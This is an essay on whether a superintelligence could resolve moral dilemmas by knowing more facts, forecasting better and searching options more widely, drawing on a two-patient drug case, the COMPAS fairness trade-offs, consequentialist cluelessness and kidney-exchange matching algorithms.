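# Could a Superintelligence Solve Moral Dilemmas by Thinking Better, Without a New Ethical Theory?

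## What a moral dilemma is and what would count as solving one

In philosophy, a moral dilemma is a situation in which a person ought to do each of two things and can do either one, but cannot do both. Plato discusses a conflict of this general kind in the first book of the *Republic*, and Sophocles built *Antigone* around another. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive task, possibly including moral reasoning. Some philosophers think such a mind could find the right answer in cases that people cannot resolve, using only moral principles that people already hold. A bolder claim is that a mind without human emotions or a human evolutionary history might reach moral conclusions that no human has reached. Both claims are hard to assess without knowing what it would take to solve a dilemma, which a simple case can help show.

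A doctor on a night shift has one dose of a drug for two patients, Nora and Samir. As far as she can tell, each will live with the drug and die without it, no second dose can arrive before morning, and nothing sets the two apart. She has a duty to treat each of them. What should she do?

The word "seem" matters because the doctor may be wrong about her situation. She may have misread a chart, or there may be a second dose in a cupboard she has never opened. Much of the help a more powerful mind could give her would consist of correcting such mistakes and finding options she has missed.

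### Cognitive power and ethical theory

Cognitive power is the ability to gather facts, forecast, search for options, draw inferences and stay consistent. It includes no particular values. A machine with a great deal of it could work out how to save the most patients or, equally well, how to save the hospital the most money. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung allows that a superintelligence might be the best there is at saying what it ought to do, and at writing ethics papers, without caring about any of it. This is an application of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Whether a superintelligence would act on the right answer is therefore a separate question from whether it could find one, which is what the doctor is asking.

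An ethical theory is a general account of what makes actions right or wrong. Utilitarianism, for example, holds that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, while Kantian ethics starts from the respect each person is owed. Having a theory is different from applying it. PhilPapers' page on metaethics puts the defence of very general principles under normative ethics and the solution of practical moral problems under applied ethics.

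Suppose two utilitarian doctors disagree about who should get the dose because one expects Nora to live another thirty years and the other expects five. They share a theory and disagree about how to apply it, so a better prognosis would settle the matter. Now suppose a utilitarian and a Kantian agree on every number in both charts. A better prognosis wouldn't settle their disagreement, because the utilitarian wants to compare the years of life the drug would add, while the Kantian thinks Nora and Samir have an equal claim to it however many years each has left.

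Metaethics is more abstract than either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* describes it as the attempt to understand the presuppositions and commitments of moral thought, talk and practice, such as whether there are moral facts and how anyone could come to know them. Much of the case for a morally superior machine depends on metaethics.

### Apparent and genuine dilemmas

In everyday speech, any hard moral problem is a dilemma. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *Moral Dilemmas*, notes that several introductory ethics anthologies use the phrase as their title, whatever the structure of the problems they contain. He narrows this broad sense to reach the strict one. If Ann would gain by lying to a potential employer, her self-interest conflicts with a moral reason, but most moral philosophers exclude such cases because they require moral reasons on both sides. Plato gives an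 example with moral reasons on both sides, in which a man has promised to return a borrowed weapon to a friend on request, and the friend now wants it to commit a harmful crime. Many philosophers would refuse to call this a dilemma either, because preventing the crime clearly matters more than keeping the promise.

Some philosophers go further and count only conflicts between moral requirements as dilemmas. A requirement is something it would be wrong to leave undone without an adequate justification or excuse. On this definition, Carol in Sinnott-Armstrong's example has no dilemma when she can help only one of two equally needy people. She has a moral reason to help each, but passing either of them by might not be wrong if she helps enough others at other times.

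The doctor is worse placed than Carol. Nora and Samir are her patients, and people can have obligations because of their jobs, as a lifeguard has towards swimmers. There is also a check for whether a requirement is real: take away the competing one and ask whether ignoring what remains would be wrong. If Samir were not on the ward, withholding the dose from Nora would be plainly wrong, and the same holds the other way round. So a genuine dilemma about the dose needs four claims to be true together:

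1. The doctor ought to give the dose to Nora.
2. The doctor ought to give the dose to Samir.
3. She can do either but not both.
4. Neither requirement overrides the other.

An apparent dilemma is a moral conflict that has a right answer the agent does not know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* calls such conflicts epistemic and genuine ones ontological. Everyone agrees that apparent dilemmas exist, but philosophers still argue over whether genuine ones do.

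A dilemma in which neither obligation prevails can look exactly like a hard case in which one does, at least to the person facing it. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who was torn between staying with his mother, who had no other consolation, and leaving to fight the Germans. Some readers think the student merely lacked information. In their view, he should have gone if he had known that he would make a real difference to the war, and stayed if he had known that he would make none. Other readers think the two obligations were equally weighty and that no forecast would have helped him. The student's confusion doesn't show which reading is right, because a person who can't tell which obligation prevails may only be unsure of the facts, the consequences or the principles that apply. Nor would resolving many hard cases with better information prove that every hard case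 can be resolved that way.

### Removing, outweighing and picking

People use "solution" for three quite different ways of getting past a conflict. A superintelligence might be very good at one of them and no better than chance at another.

Sometimes the conflict disappears. A colleague finds a second dose, or half a dose turns out to be enough for each patient, so claim 3 is false. Or Samir's blood test shows that he has a different illness, which the drug does not treat, so claim 2 is false. This is the best result available, because nobody has to weigh Nora against Samir, and it requires no moral insight beyond what the doctor already had.

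In other cases one requirement outweighs the other. Suppose the drug would almost certainly save Nora but would give Samir only a slim chance. Claim 4 is then false, at least if chances of survival should decide between patients with otherwise equal claims. Samir still needs the drug, though, and goes without it. Sinnott-Armstrong warns against confusing overriding a requirement with cancelling it, because an overridden requirement can keep some of its moral force, as a physical force does when it meets a stronger one. The doctor may owe Samir an explanation and whatever other care she can give. Philosophers call this the moral remainder, which is what is still owed or fittingly regretted after the best available choice.

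Sometimes nothing favours either patient and time is short, so the doctor tosses a coin. Some people think this solves the dilemma, and *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* sets out their reasoning. If the reasons on one side are stronger, only that action is required. If the reasons are equally strong, the agent has a single requirement to do one or the other. On this view claims 1 and 2 were never true as they stand, because the doctor was only required to give the dose to one of the two, Nora or Samir, and after the coin toss she has done so. The view fits everyday judgement, since few would say that a bystander who can save only one of two drowning people does wrong whichever one she saves. Those who believe in genuine dilemmas can reply that the coin settled what the doctor did but left one requirement unmet.

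Whoever is right about that, picking gives no reason for choosing Nora over Samir. If nothing favours either patient, a superintelligence has no deciding reason to find. It could establish that the tie is real, which a tired doctor can't do, but it would still have to pick at random, as the doctor would.

### When a solution needs no new theory

To assess whether more thinking could solve dilemmas without a new ethical theory, we need a test for whether a solution requires one. A workable test is that a solution needs no new theory if every basic moral premise it uses was already accepted. A premise is basic if it does not follow from other accepted moral premises together with the facts.

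We can run the test by writing the solution out as an argument and separating the factual premises from the moral ones. In the version of the case where the drug would almost certainly save Nora and would probably fail Samir, the moral premise is that when two patients have equal claims and only one can have the drug, it should go to the one it is much more likely to save. The doctor already believed that, and the other premises are medical facts, so the solution passes. A solution would fail if a machine recommended Samir on the grounds that his mind has a property no human has ever noticed, and that lives with more of this property count for more. The machine might be right, but nobody held that moral premise before, so its solution relies on a new theory.

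A solution that passes the test need not be obvious. Mathematicians derive surprising theorems from axioms that are centuries old, and a long chain of inference from familiar moral principles could likewise lead to a conclusion that nobody expected, without requiring a new theory.

The test has two weaknesses. The first is that people accept different principles. A solution that compares years of life may rely on a principle that a utilitarian already accepts and a Kantian rejects, so anyone who claims to have solved a dilemma with accepted principles has to specify who accepts them.

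The other is weight. Nearly everyone accepts that one should save lives and keep promises, but W. D. Ross pointed out that neither kind of duty always outweighs the other. Suppose the doctor promised Samir the dose yesterday, and Nora's chance of survival with it is ten percentage points better than his. If a machine says the promise is worth twelve points, it is using a premise the doctor has probably never held. The solution passes if the machine can derive that figure from other judgments she already makes. Otherwise the figure, though it looks like arithmetic, is a new basic premise.

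*Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) describes abilities on both sides of this line. Lu suggests that an artificial superintelligence could correct for biases such as framing effects, encode many moral frameworks as formal models and simulate outcomes exhaustively to find the best action. These abilities seem to make better use of what people already have. The superintelligence might also test alternative foundational principles and reformulate its own normative axioms, which would be new theory. Simulation alone can't identify the best action, because an action is best only according to some framework. If the utilitarian model selects Nora and the Kantian model selects a coin toss, running both a billion times will not reconcile them. The machine would need a further premise that few people have, about how to rank the frameworks.

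### Bostrom's condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and careful statement of the optimistic view in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. He writes that "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit", such an intellect could do it better than human thinkers. He applies this claim to ethical questions in so far as they have correct answers that can be reached by reasoning and weighing evidence.

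Both halves are substantial. Whether Nora is likelier than Samir to survive the night is a question that meets them easily. Whether an equal chance for each patient matters more than the expected number of years saved may or may not, and that depends on metaethics:

- Moral realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Many add that the facts are independent of what anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, there may be something for a superintelligence to discover.
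- Non-cognitivists hold that moral statements are not in the business of being true or false, and that they express something like attitudes. A superintelligence could then check the doctor's attitudes for consistency, and Lu notes that some non-cognitivists do make room for moral logic, but it would have no further fact to report about which attitude is correct.
- Error theorists hold that moral statements aim at the truth and systematically miss it, because there are no objective moral facts. A superintelligence that shared this view would have no correct moral answer to give.

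Philosophers have not settled whether moral realism is true. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, describes a survey of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62 per cent accept or lean towards moral realism and 26 per cent accept or lean towards anti-realism. Realism suits Bostrom's claim best, but it is not enough on its own. There could be moral facts that no amount of reasoning reaches. A realist can also hold that in some conflicts neither requirement overrides the other, and a perfect reasoner would then report that neither does.

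Other writers have been less guarded than Bostrom was in 2003. Lu says in passing that morality "is also a cognitive task", a point Bostrom left open, and infers that an AI with broadly human-level abilities must have at least average human moral capacities. Bostrom later described the idea that humans understand right and wrong imperfectly and that a superintelligence could understand them better. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018), a paper on computers in morally loaded settings, traces his purely cognitive description of such work to robust realist premises. This objection has some force against the later wording but much less against the 2003 sentence, which does not commit him to a view about how far its condition holds.

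Bostrom also offers a fallback that assumes less. People who are unsure how to evaluate some outcomes could ask the superintelligence to estimate how they would have evaluated them after thinking for a very long time, with better memory and more intelligence. This requires only facts about what people would conclude, not moral facts independent of human judgment. But those people would have to reach a conclusion, and preferably the same one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's related 2004 proposal, which *Taking Turing by Surprise?* quotes, relies on extrapolated wishes only where they converge. If, after careful reflection, the doctor would choose Nora and her colleague would flip a coin, the estimate will reproduce their disagreement.

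### Where cognitive power could act

Some of what a superintelligence might do for the doctor depends very little on metaethics. There are five ways in which greater cognitive power could bear on her case:

- **More facts.** Better tests and forecasts might show that Samir will recover without the drug, or that it cannot help Nora.
- **More options.** A wider search might turn up a substitute drug, a safe way to split the dose, or a hospital across town with stock to spare.
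- **Better use of accepted principles.** The doctor may have overlooked a promise, or be about to treat Samir by a rule that she refused to apply to another patient last week.
- **Freedom from emotion.** She has known Nora for years, and Samir's daughter is crying in the corridor.
- **Freedom from evolved bias.** She may feel more for the patient who reminds her of her own family, for reasons that have to do with how her ancestors survived and nothing to do with who should get the drug.

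## Knowing more facts and forecasting consequences better

Suppose the doctor knows less about Nora and Samir than she did before. Each has a 50 per cent chance of dying without the drug, independently of the other, and the drug always works. She can't tell whether one, both or neither of them needs it.

If she picks blindly, the patient who gets the dose lives and the other has an even chance of dying, so she should expect 0.5 deaths. A perfect test would show her who will die untreated. It has four possible results, all equally likely:

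| Who would die without the drug | What the doctor does | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Treats either or nobody | 0 |
| Only Nora | Treats Nora | 0 |
| Only Samir | Treats Samir | 0 |
| Both | Has to choose | 1 |

With the test, she should expect 0.25 deaths, half as many as before. The conflict disappears in three cases out of four, because she has no duty to give the drug to someone who will recover without it, and remains only when both patients need the dose. The test doesn't change her moral principle, which is to give the drug to whoever will die without it.

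Decision theorists call the improvement, here a quarter of a death avoided, the value of the information. It is also the most harm she should accept to get the test result. If waiting for the result would add more than 0.25 expected deaths, she should pick blindly and start treatment.

A less reliable test still helps. Suppose it gives the right result for each patient 80 per cent of the time. If she treats whoever tests positive, and tosses a coin when the results match, she should expect 0.35 deaths.

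Less obviously, testing one patient can save as many lives as testing both. Suppose the doctor tests only Nora, and the test is perfectly accurate. If Nora needs the drug, she gets it, and Samir has an even chance of dying. If Nora doesn't need it, Samir gets it and both live. Expected deaths are again 0.25, but Samir bears the whole risk because Nora always survives. If the doctor tests both and tosses a coin when both need the dose, each has a one in eight chance of dying. The second test doesn't reduce expected deaths, but it lets her share the risk equally.

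The value of information also depends on the circumstances. If Nora and Samir have the same infection, and it is either deadly to both or harmless to both, a perfect test saves no one. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 with or without the test. A superintelligence could lower that number only by finding another dose.

### When better prediction shrinks a conflict between principles

The doctor had one principle but knew too few facts. In other cases, people hold several principles that they can't all satisfy, given the facts. One of the best-studied examples comes from American courts, where officials use statistical tools to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges may consult these estimates when deciding on bail, parole or, in some states, a sentence.

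Journalists at ProPublica examined one such tool, COMPAS, and concluded that it was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) checked the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found support for both sets of figures. She also showed that the two standards of fairness cannot both be met when the groups reoffend at different rates.

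Her argument rests on an identity that connects four quantities:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of a group who go on to reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who go on to reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk.

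The identity is only a matter of counting. Take 1,000 people in a group where half will reoffend. With an FNR of 0.2, the tool correctly labels 400 of the 500 reoffenders high-risk. If the PPV is 0.8, those 400 make up four fifths of all the high-risk labels, so another 100 labels are wrong. Those 100 people come from the 500 who will not reoffend, which gives a false positive rate of 20 per cent. The same steps for a group with a base rate of 20 per cent give a quite different result:

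| Per 1,000 people, with an FNR of 0.2 | Group A (base rate 50%) | Group B (base rate 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong high-risk labels if the PPV is 0.8 | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate if the PPV is 0.8 | 20% | 5% |
| Wrong high-risk labels if the PPV is 0.99 | about 4 | about 1.6 |
| False positive rate if the PPV is 0.99 | about 0.8% | about 0.2% |

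At a PPV of 0.8, a high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but an innocent member of group A is four times as likely to get one. If officials instead required equal error rates, with 20 per cent false positives and 20 per cent misses in each group, half of the high-risk labels in group B would be wrong, compared with a fifth in group A. Someone will have a fair complaint either way. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. That difference guarantees some imbalance in error rates at any cutoff where the labels are equally reliable.

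At a PPV of 0.99, the conflict is much smaller, even though the moral principles are unchanged. The gap between the groups falls from 15 percentage points to about 0.6, and the number of wrongly labelled people in group A falls from 100 to about four.

However, an innocent member of group A is still four times as likely as an innocent member of group B to get a high-risk label, because the PPV term is the same for both groups and cancels out when we divide one rate by the other. ProPublica put its complaint as a ratio, so anyone who thinks the relative burden is what matters could make the same complaint about the better tool, though on behalf of far fewer people. The complaint would no longer apply only if the PPV were exactly 1, because then no innocent person would get a high-risk label.

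Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give probabilities instead of labels. Their first condition is that scores should be accurate within each group, so that about 30 per cent of the people with a score of 30 per cent reoffend, whichever group they belong to. The second is that people who will reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who won't reoffend should too. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. They can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

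The proof applies to any method of producing scores, so it covers human judges and would cover a superintelligence. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the tool already has the exact reoffending rate for people with a given record. If 100 defendants have identical records and 40 of them will reoffend, the best estimate from those records is a 40 per cent risk for each defendant. A superintelligence with the same records could not improve on that estimate. It would need facts that the records leave out, and collecting them could mean watching people closely, which raises a privacy question that the cruder tool did not.

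### What better prediction leaves open

Better prediction also makes some moral weights matter less. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future offender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Officials using a poor prediction tool have to settle on a ratio, because it determines where they put the cutoff. If the tool were nearly perfect, they could disagree about the ratio by a factor of five and still make almost all the same decisions.

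Better forecasts would not settle other questions, such as whether a court may detain someone on the basis of a prediction at all. A person who thinks punishment must be for what someone has already done will object to locking a man up for a robbery he is expected to commit next year. The objection is no weaker when the forecast is 99 per cent reliable than when it is 60 per cent reliable, and some people may find it stronger, since the court would be treating a free choice as though the man had already made it. Someone who thinks courts exist to protect the public will see the more reliable forecast as a stronger reason to detain him.

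The purpose of the forecast also matters. Chouldechova points out that American federal courts have a tool meant to guide efforts to reduce risk, so a high score may bring help rather than a penalty. A false positive there gives someone support he didn't need, which is a much smaller wrong than an undeserved month in jail.

Forecasting also requires choosing what to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as future arrest, and a perfect forecast of arrests is partly a forecast of where the police will be. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, two people who commit the same offence may have different chances of arrest, and a tool that predicts arrests perfectly could rate one of them as more dangerous. A superintelligence could presumably estimate offences instead, but someone would still have to decide that the court should care about offences, and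 which ones.

### How much moral disagreement rests on facts

ProPublica and Northpointe agreed about the records but disagreed about what a fair tool has to equalise. With much better forecasts, they would have had far less to disagree about. So a moral disagreement can depend on facts that both sides accept, because those facts may force a choice between principles that both sides would like to satisfy.

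In the more familiar case, people disagree because they believe different facts. Two officials disagree about a vaccine mandate because one thinks the vaccine stops transmission and the other thinks it doesn't. Some moral realists hold that most moral disagreement comes from different factual beliefs, bias or careless reasoning, and that well-informed people would largely agree. If they are right, a superintelligence that supplied everyone with the facts would settle much of this disagreement.

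Lu claims, more modestly, that people from different cultural backgrounds can reach similar ethical conclusions when they have the same evidence and reasoning processes. This is plausible, and Lu cites work in moral psychology to support it. But it leaves open how often they would do so, and what happens when they start from different basic premises.

We can test whether a moral disagreement is factual by asking each side what it would think if it turned out to be wrong about the facts. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty says that it deters murder. If she would give up her support on learning that it doesn't, her disagreement with opponents is factual, but if she would then say that murderers deserve to die anyway, her support never depended much on deterrence. People often argue about facts because facts are easier to argue about, and their moral views sometimes lead them to believe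 convenient factual claims. The amount of factual argument in a moral dispute is therefore a poor guide to how much of the dispute new facts would resolve.

More facts can even produce disagreement, because people with different principles sometimes agree on what to do only while they lack information. The utilitarian and Kantian doctors from earlier are both content to toss a coin while neither knows how long Nora or Samir would live. If a machine then predicts that Nora would live another thirty years and Samir five, the utilitarian will want to treat Nora, but the Kantian will still want to toss the coin.

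So a superintelligence that offered only facts would probably settle many moral disputes and sharpen some others. I don't think anyone can tell from the current disputes how many it would settle and how many it would sharpen, because the people in them have rarely had to say what they would conclude if the facts went against them.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

In a chaotic system like the weather, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so even enormous gains in knowledge of that state extend forecasts only modestly. Suppose the error in a storm forecast doubles every two days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by about 20 days, because the error would have to double about ten more times to reach its old size. Instruments a million times more precise would extend it by about 40 days.

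This limit on forecasting hardly matters for many dilemmas, though it does when the right choice depends on a single distant event. The doctor wants to know whether a storm will close the road before a second dose can arrive in the morning, and an ordinary forecast covers that. A city deciding whether to build a sea wall can't find out whether a storm will strike on a given day in ten years' time, but it can estimate how many severe storms to expect in a decade, because averages are often predictable even when single events aren't.

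A different weakness of forecasts about people is that people react to them. Suppose a health ministry asks a superintelligence whether a drug will run out this winter. If the ministry announces a shortage, clinics will stockpile and the drug will run out. If it announces that supplies are sufficient, clinics will order as usual and supplies will last. Each forecast would come true if published, so the ministry can't choose between them on accuracy alone and has to decide which outcome it wants. That choice is easy here, but it would be harder if stockpiling protected some patients at the expense of others.

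Acting on a forecast can also prevent anyone from checking whether it was right. A judge who detains a man because he is likely to reoffend never learns whether he would have done so. The court collects outcomes mainly for the people it released, so a tool trained on its records may learn little about the people it detained.

### Cluelessness about distant effects

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that our ignorance of the distant future is a serious problem for consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge actions by their consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out his premises. Actions that affect which people will come to exist typically have massive effects that we cannot trace. Many important actions are of this kind, and a great many trivial ones help to cause them. The consequences we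 can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total.

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of pausing to help an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes the journeys of other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of seconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. Everything that child does then follows in part from the pause. Those effects will probably matter more than one person's safe crossing.

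Greaves shows why the distant effects of an action probably don't cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to be a step up or down in value, the steps partly cancel, but the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of their number. After 100 steps of one unit it averages about 8 units, and after 10,000 steps about 80. If the benefit we can foresee is worth one unit, the unforeseen effects will usually outweigh it. She concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one action will in fact have better consequences than another.

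The doctor can still have a reason to choose by using expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. Saving either Nora or Samir might lead to a great scientist or a tyrant being born in 200 years. If she has no more reason to expect either result from one choice than from the other, these possibilities don't affect the comparison, which then depends only on the foreseeable effects.

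This reasoning needs a principle of indifference, under which we should give equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no evidence favouring any of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and it can give conflicting probabilities depending on how we divide the possibilities. Suppose someone is about to draw a book from a shelf, and we know only that each cover has a single colour. If we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", red gets a probability of one half. If we divide them into ten separate colours, red gets one tenth. Greaves thinks indifference is far less problematic than Lenman supposes, at least where the possibilities mirror each other as they do for Nora and Samir.

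Greaves finds a harder problem in what she calls complex cluelessness, where indifference doesn't apply. A programme that saves many children's lives might affect population, schooling and politics for generations. We have reasons to expect some of those effects to be good and different reasons to expect others to be bad, so we can't just assume they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

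*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares his title, defends consequentialism in another way. It argues that the question of what fundamentally matters comes before the question of whether we can reliably track it. That seems right as a defence of the theory, but it is less help to a doctor asking which patient to treat.

A superintelligence could foresee more consequences, and some of them would clearly favour one action. But its foresight might also turn simple cluelessness into complex cluelessness. Where the doctor has no reason to think either choice would lead to a better future, the machine might have weak evidence that Nora's survival makes one good outcome and two bad ones slightly more likely. It would then have to weigh considerations that the doctor could ignore. It would also have to decide whether a patient's claim to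 treatment should depend on what her descendants might do, a moral question the doctor has probably never needed to answer.

### The cost of working out the answer

Even a mind that knows all the relevant facts has to work out what follows from them. Suppose a hospital director in a drug shortage has 30 possible measures, such as postponing an operation or moving a patient to another ward, and can carry out any combination. The measures interact, so she can't score each one separately and add up the results. There are just over a billion combinations, which a computer that evaluates a billion a second could check in about a second. With 60 measures it would need about 37 years, and with 90 about 39 billion years. Making the computer a million times faster would let it handle only about 20 more measures in the same time.

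Reynolds's *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (2005) defines what an agent must do to satisfy hedonism, consequentialism and deontology (the view that actions must conform to duties or rules), then analyses how the computing time required for each grows. Hedonism was the least complex, while consequentialism and deontology were equally complex. Lindner and colleagues (2020) got a different result when they studied the evaluation of action plans. The time needed to check a plan against certain deontological principles grew only in proportion to the size of the problem, while checking it against utilitarianism was far harder.

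The two results need not contradict each other, because the amount of computation required depends on how a theory is translated into a computing problem. To apply a rule against lying, a machine may only need to check a plan for lies. To apply Kant's rule to act only on principles that everyone could follow, it may have to work out what would happen if everyone acted on the principle behind the plan.

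Many of the problems that arise here are NP-hard, which means they are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that any method that solves every case of such a problem exactly will need explosively more time as the cases get larger. If they are right, no utilitarian machine, however intelligent, can always find the best plan in time.

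A very powerful reasoner could still do well, because a hardness result concerns the worst cases, and the director's case may be small or have a structure that makes it easy. If the 90 measures fall into nine groups of ten that don't affect one another, the machine can treat each group separately and evaluate about 9,000 combinations in all. It can also accept a plan that is close to the best, though approximation has limits too. Even rough estimates of probabilities in a large network of causes are NP-hard to obtain in general, although they are manageable for some networks. Human brains face the same hardness, so a superintelligence doesn't need to find the best plan to improve on the director's.

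Whether an approximate solution is good enough is partly a moral question. Suppose a method is guaranteed to save at least 99 per cent as many people as the best plan would. If the best plan would save 1,000 people, the method could leave up to ten of them to die. A utilitarian can accept this when nobody could have found a better plan in time. Someone who believes that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person will find it much harder to accept a method that breaks that rule 1 per cent of the time.

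## Finding options that nobody had listed

Suppose a perfect test shows that Nora and Samir will both die without the drug. The doctor now has every medical fact that bears on her choice, but her two duties still conflict because she has only one dose. She could resolve the conflict by finding a way to treat both patients, such as calling a hospital across town that has a spare dose.

Her duties to Nora and Samir rule out every action that leaves either of them untreated. These duties conflict only if they rule out everything in her option set, meaning all the actions open to her, whether or not she has thought of them. If even one action remains, she can fulfill both duties.

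Finding that action is a search problem. The doctor, or a machine helping her, has to generate possible actions and check each one against both duties. The checking is often easy, since anyone can see that two doses will treat two patients, but a useful action can be hard to think of because it may depend on several facts that no one person knows. Perhaps the other hospital stocks the drug under a different brand name, its pharmacist can release a dose only to a registered courier, and a nearby taxi firm is registered as a courier. A machine that knew all this could put the plan together at once. The doctor could then confirm the plan with two phone calls, without trusting the machine's moral judgment.

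The check has to cover her other duties too. A machine that checked only the first two duties might propose taking a dose from a patient on another ward, which would treat Nora and Samir but kill that patient.

A new option can also make the doctor's choice harder. Suppose half a dose either works for both patients or works for neither, and the machine estimates a 60 per cent chance that it works. Splitting the dose would save 1.2 lives on average and give each patient better odds than tossing a coin for the whole dose. But there is a 40 per cent chance that both will die, whereas giving the whole dose to one patient saves somebody for certain. Instead of choosing between two equally good options, the doctor now has to decide how much it matters to avoid losing both patients.

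### Kidney exchange

Hospitals have been running searches of this kind for years. People with kidney failure can have dialysis, in which a machine filters their blood several times a week, but *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets* (Abraham, Blum and Sandholm, 2007) reports that only 12 per cent of dialysis patients survive ten years. A transplant is better, but there aren't enough kidneys, and 4,052 people in the United States died waiting for one in 2005. Paying donors might bring in more, but most people who have considered the trade in organs think it is wrong, and American law forbids it. A health system seems to have to choose between letting patients die and letting people sell their organs.

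Many patients who need a kidney have a relative or friend who would give them one but whose blood or tissue type doesn't match. Hospitals used to send these donors home. Suppose three patients, A, B and C, each have such a donor. Donor A's kidney suits patient B, donor B's suits patient C, and donor C's suits patient A. If any two pairs swapped, only one of the two patients would get a kidney that suits them. But if all three donors give at once, all three patients get one.

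This solution relies on old moral principles and needs no new theory of what people owe one another. The principles are that we should save people when we can, and that we should not buy organs or take them without consent. Some people doubted whether exchanging one kidney for another was legal under the ban on buying organs, until Congress exempted paired donation in 2007.

With three pairs, a nurse could find the circle on the back of an envelope. With thousands, the number of possible swaps explodes, as Abraham and colleagues found when they simulated exchanges using data on real American patients:

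| Patients | Possible two-way and three-way swaps | Patients who get a kidney if only two-way swaps are allowed | Patients who get one if swaps can be any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,760 | 40 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 million | 535 | 561 |
| 5,000 | 360 million | 2,530 | 2,590 |

These are averages over ten simulated exchanges of each size. Choosing one swap can also rule out others, because each donor can give only one kidney. For example, four pairs might be in a row, with each able to swap only with its neighbours. If the hospital matches the middle two first, it saves two patients but leaves the pairs at the ends with no one to swap with. It could save all four by matching the first pair with the second and the third with the fourth.

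In practice, a swap can include only a few donor-patient pairs, because surgeons do all its operations at the same time. Nobody can enforce a promise to donate an organ, so a donor could otherwise back out once their own patient had a kidney. A three-way swap takes between 9 and 18 doctors, about 12 nurses and almost 6 operating rooms. Computers can quickly find the best set of swaps if every swap is two-way or if swaps can be any length, but a limit of three pairs per swap makes the problem NP-hard.

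Abraham and colleagues got round this without settling for an approximate answer, which they thought could lead to deaths. Their program starts with about 400,000 of the possible swaps and finds the best combination of those, at first allowing fractions of a swap because that makes the calculation much easier. Then it looks for a swap outside the selection that would improve the result, adds it and solves the problem again. When no swap would improve the result, the program searches for a solution in whole swaps. It also has a shortcut for proving that a solution is the best possible. The problem is easy to solve when swaps can be any length, and no set of short swaps can beat that answer, so the program can stop if it finds a set that equals it.

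The program found the best solution for 10,000 patients on a desktop computer with one gigabyte of memory, while the best earlier software ran out of memory at about 900 patients. In December 2006 the Alliance for Paired Donation, an American kidney exchange, began using the new program to match patients every two weeks.

The Alliance later found a way to avoid simultaneous surgery as well. A donor with no patient of their own gives a kidney to the first pair, whose donor then gives to the second pair, and so on. Each pair receives a kidney before it gives one, so if someone backs out, the next patient misses that kidney but still has a donor to offer in another swap. *Kidney Exchange and the Alliance for Paired Donation* estimates that these chains increased the number of transplants through exchange programmes by more than 10 per cent. It also credits the Alliance's methods with saving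 more than 1,000 lives at the other hospitals and programmes that adopted them.

The simulations also show where searching stops helping. In the exchanges with 10,000 patients, two-way swaps alone provided kidneys for about 5,470 on average, and swaps of any length for about 5,590. No swap was available for the other 4,400 or so. A superintelligence limited to swaps among the same patients and donors could not have done better. It would have needed to find more donors, or a way to stop the body from rejecting a badly matched kidney.

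### When equally good matchings save different people

Suppose one pair, Yusuf and his brother, can swap with either Xenia and her husband or Zoe and her sister, but Xenia's and Zoe's pairs can't swap with each other. Either swap saves two patients. Yusuf gets a kidney in both cases, but either Xenia or Zoe goes without.

A program that maximises the number of transplants ranks these swaps equally, so which one it picks may depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which a clerk entered the names. The conflict between Xenia and Zoe is the same kind as the one between Nora and Samir, and it remains even after an exhaustive search.

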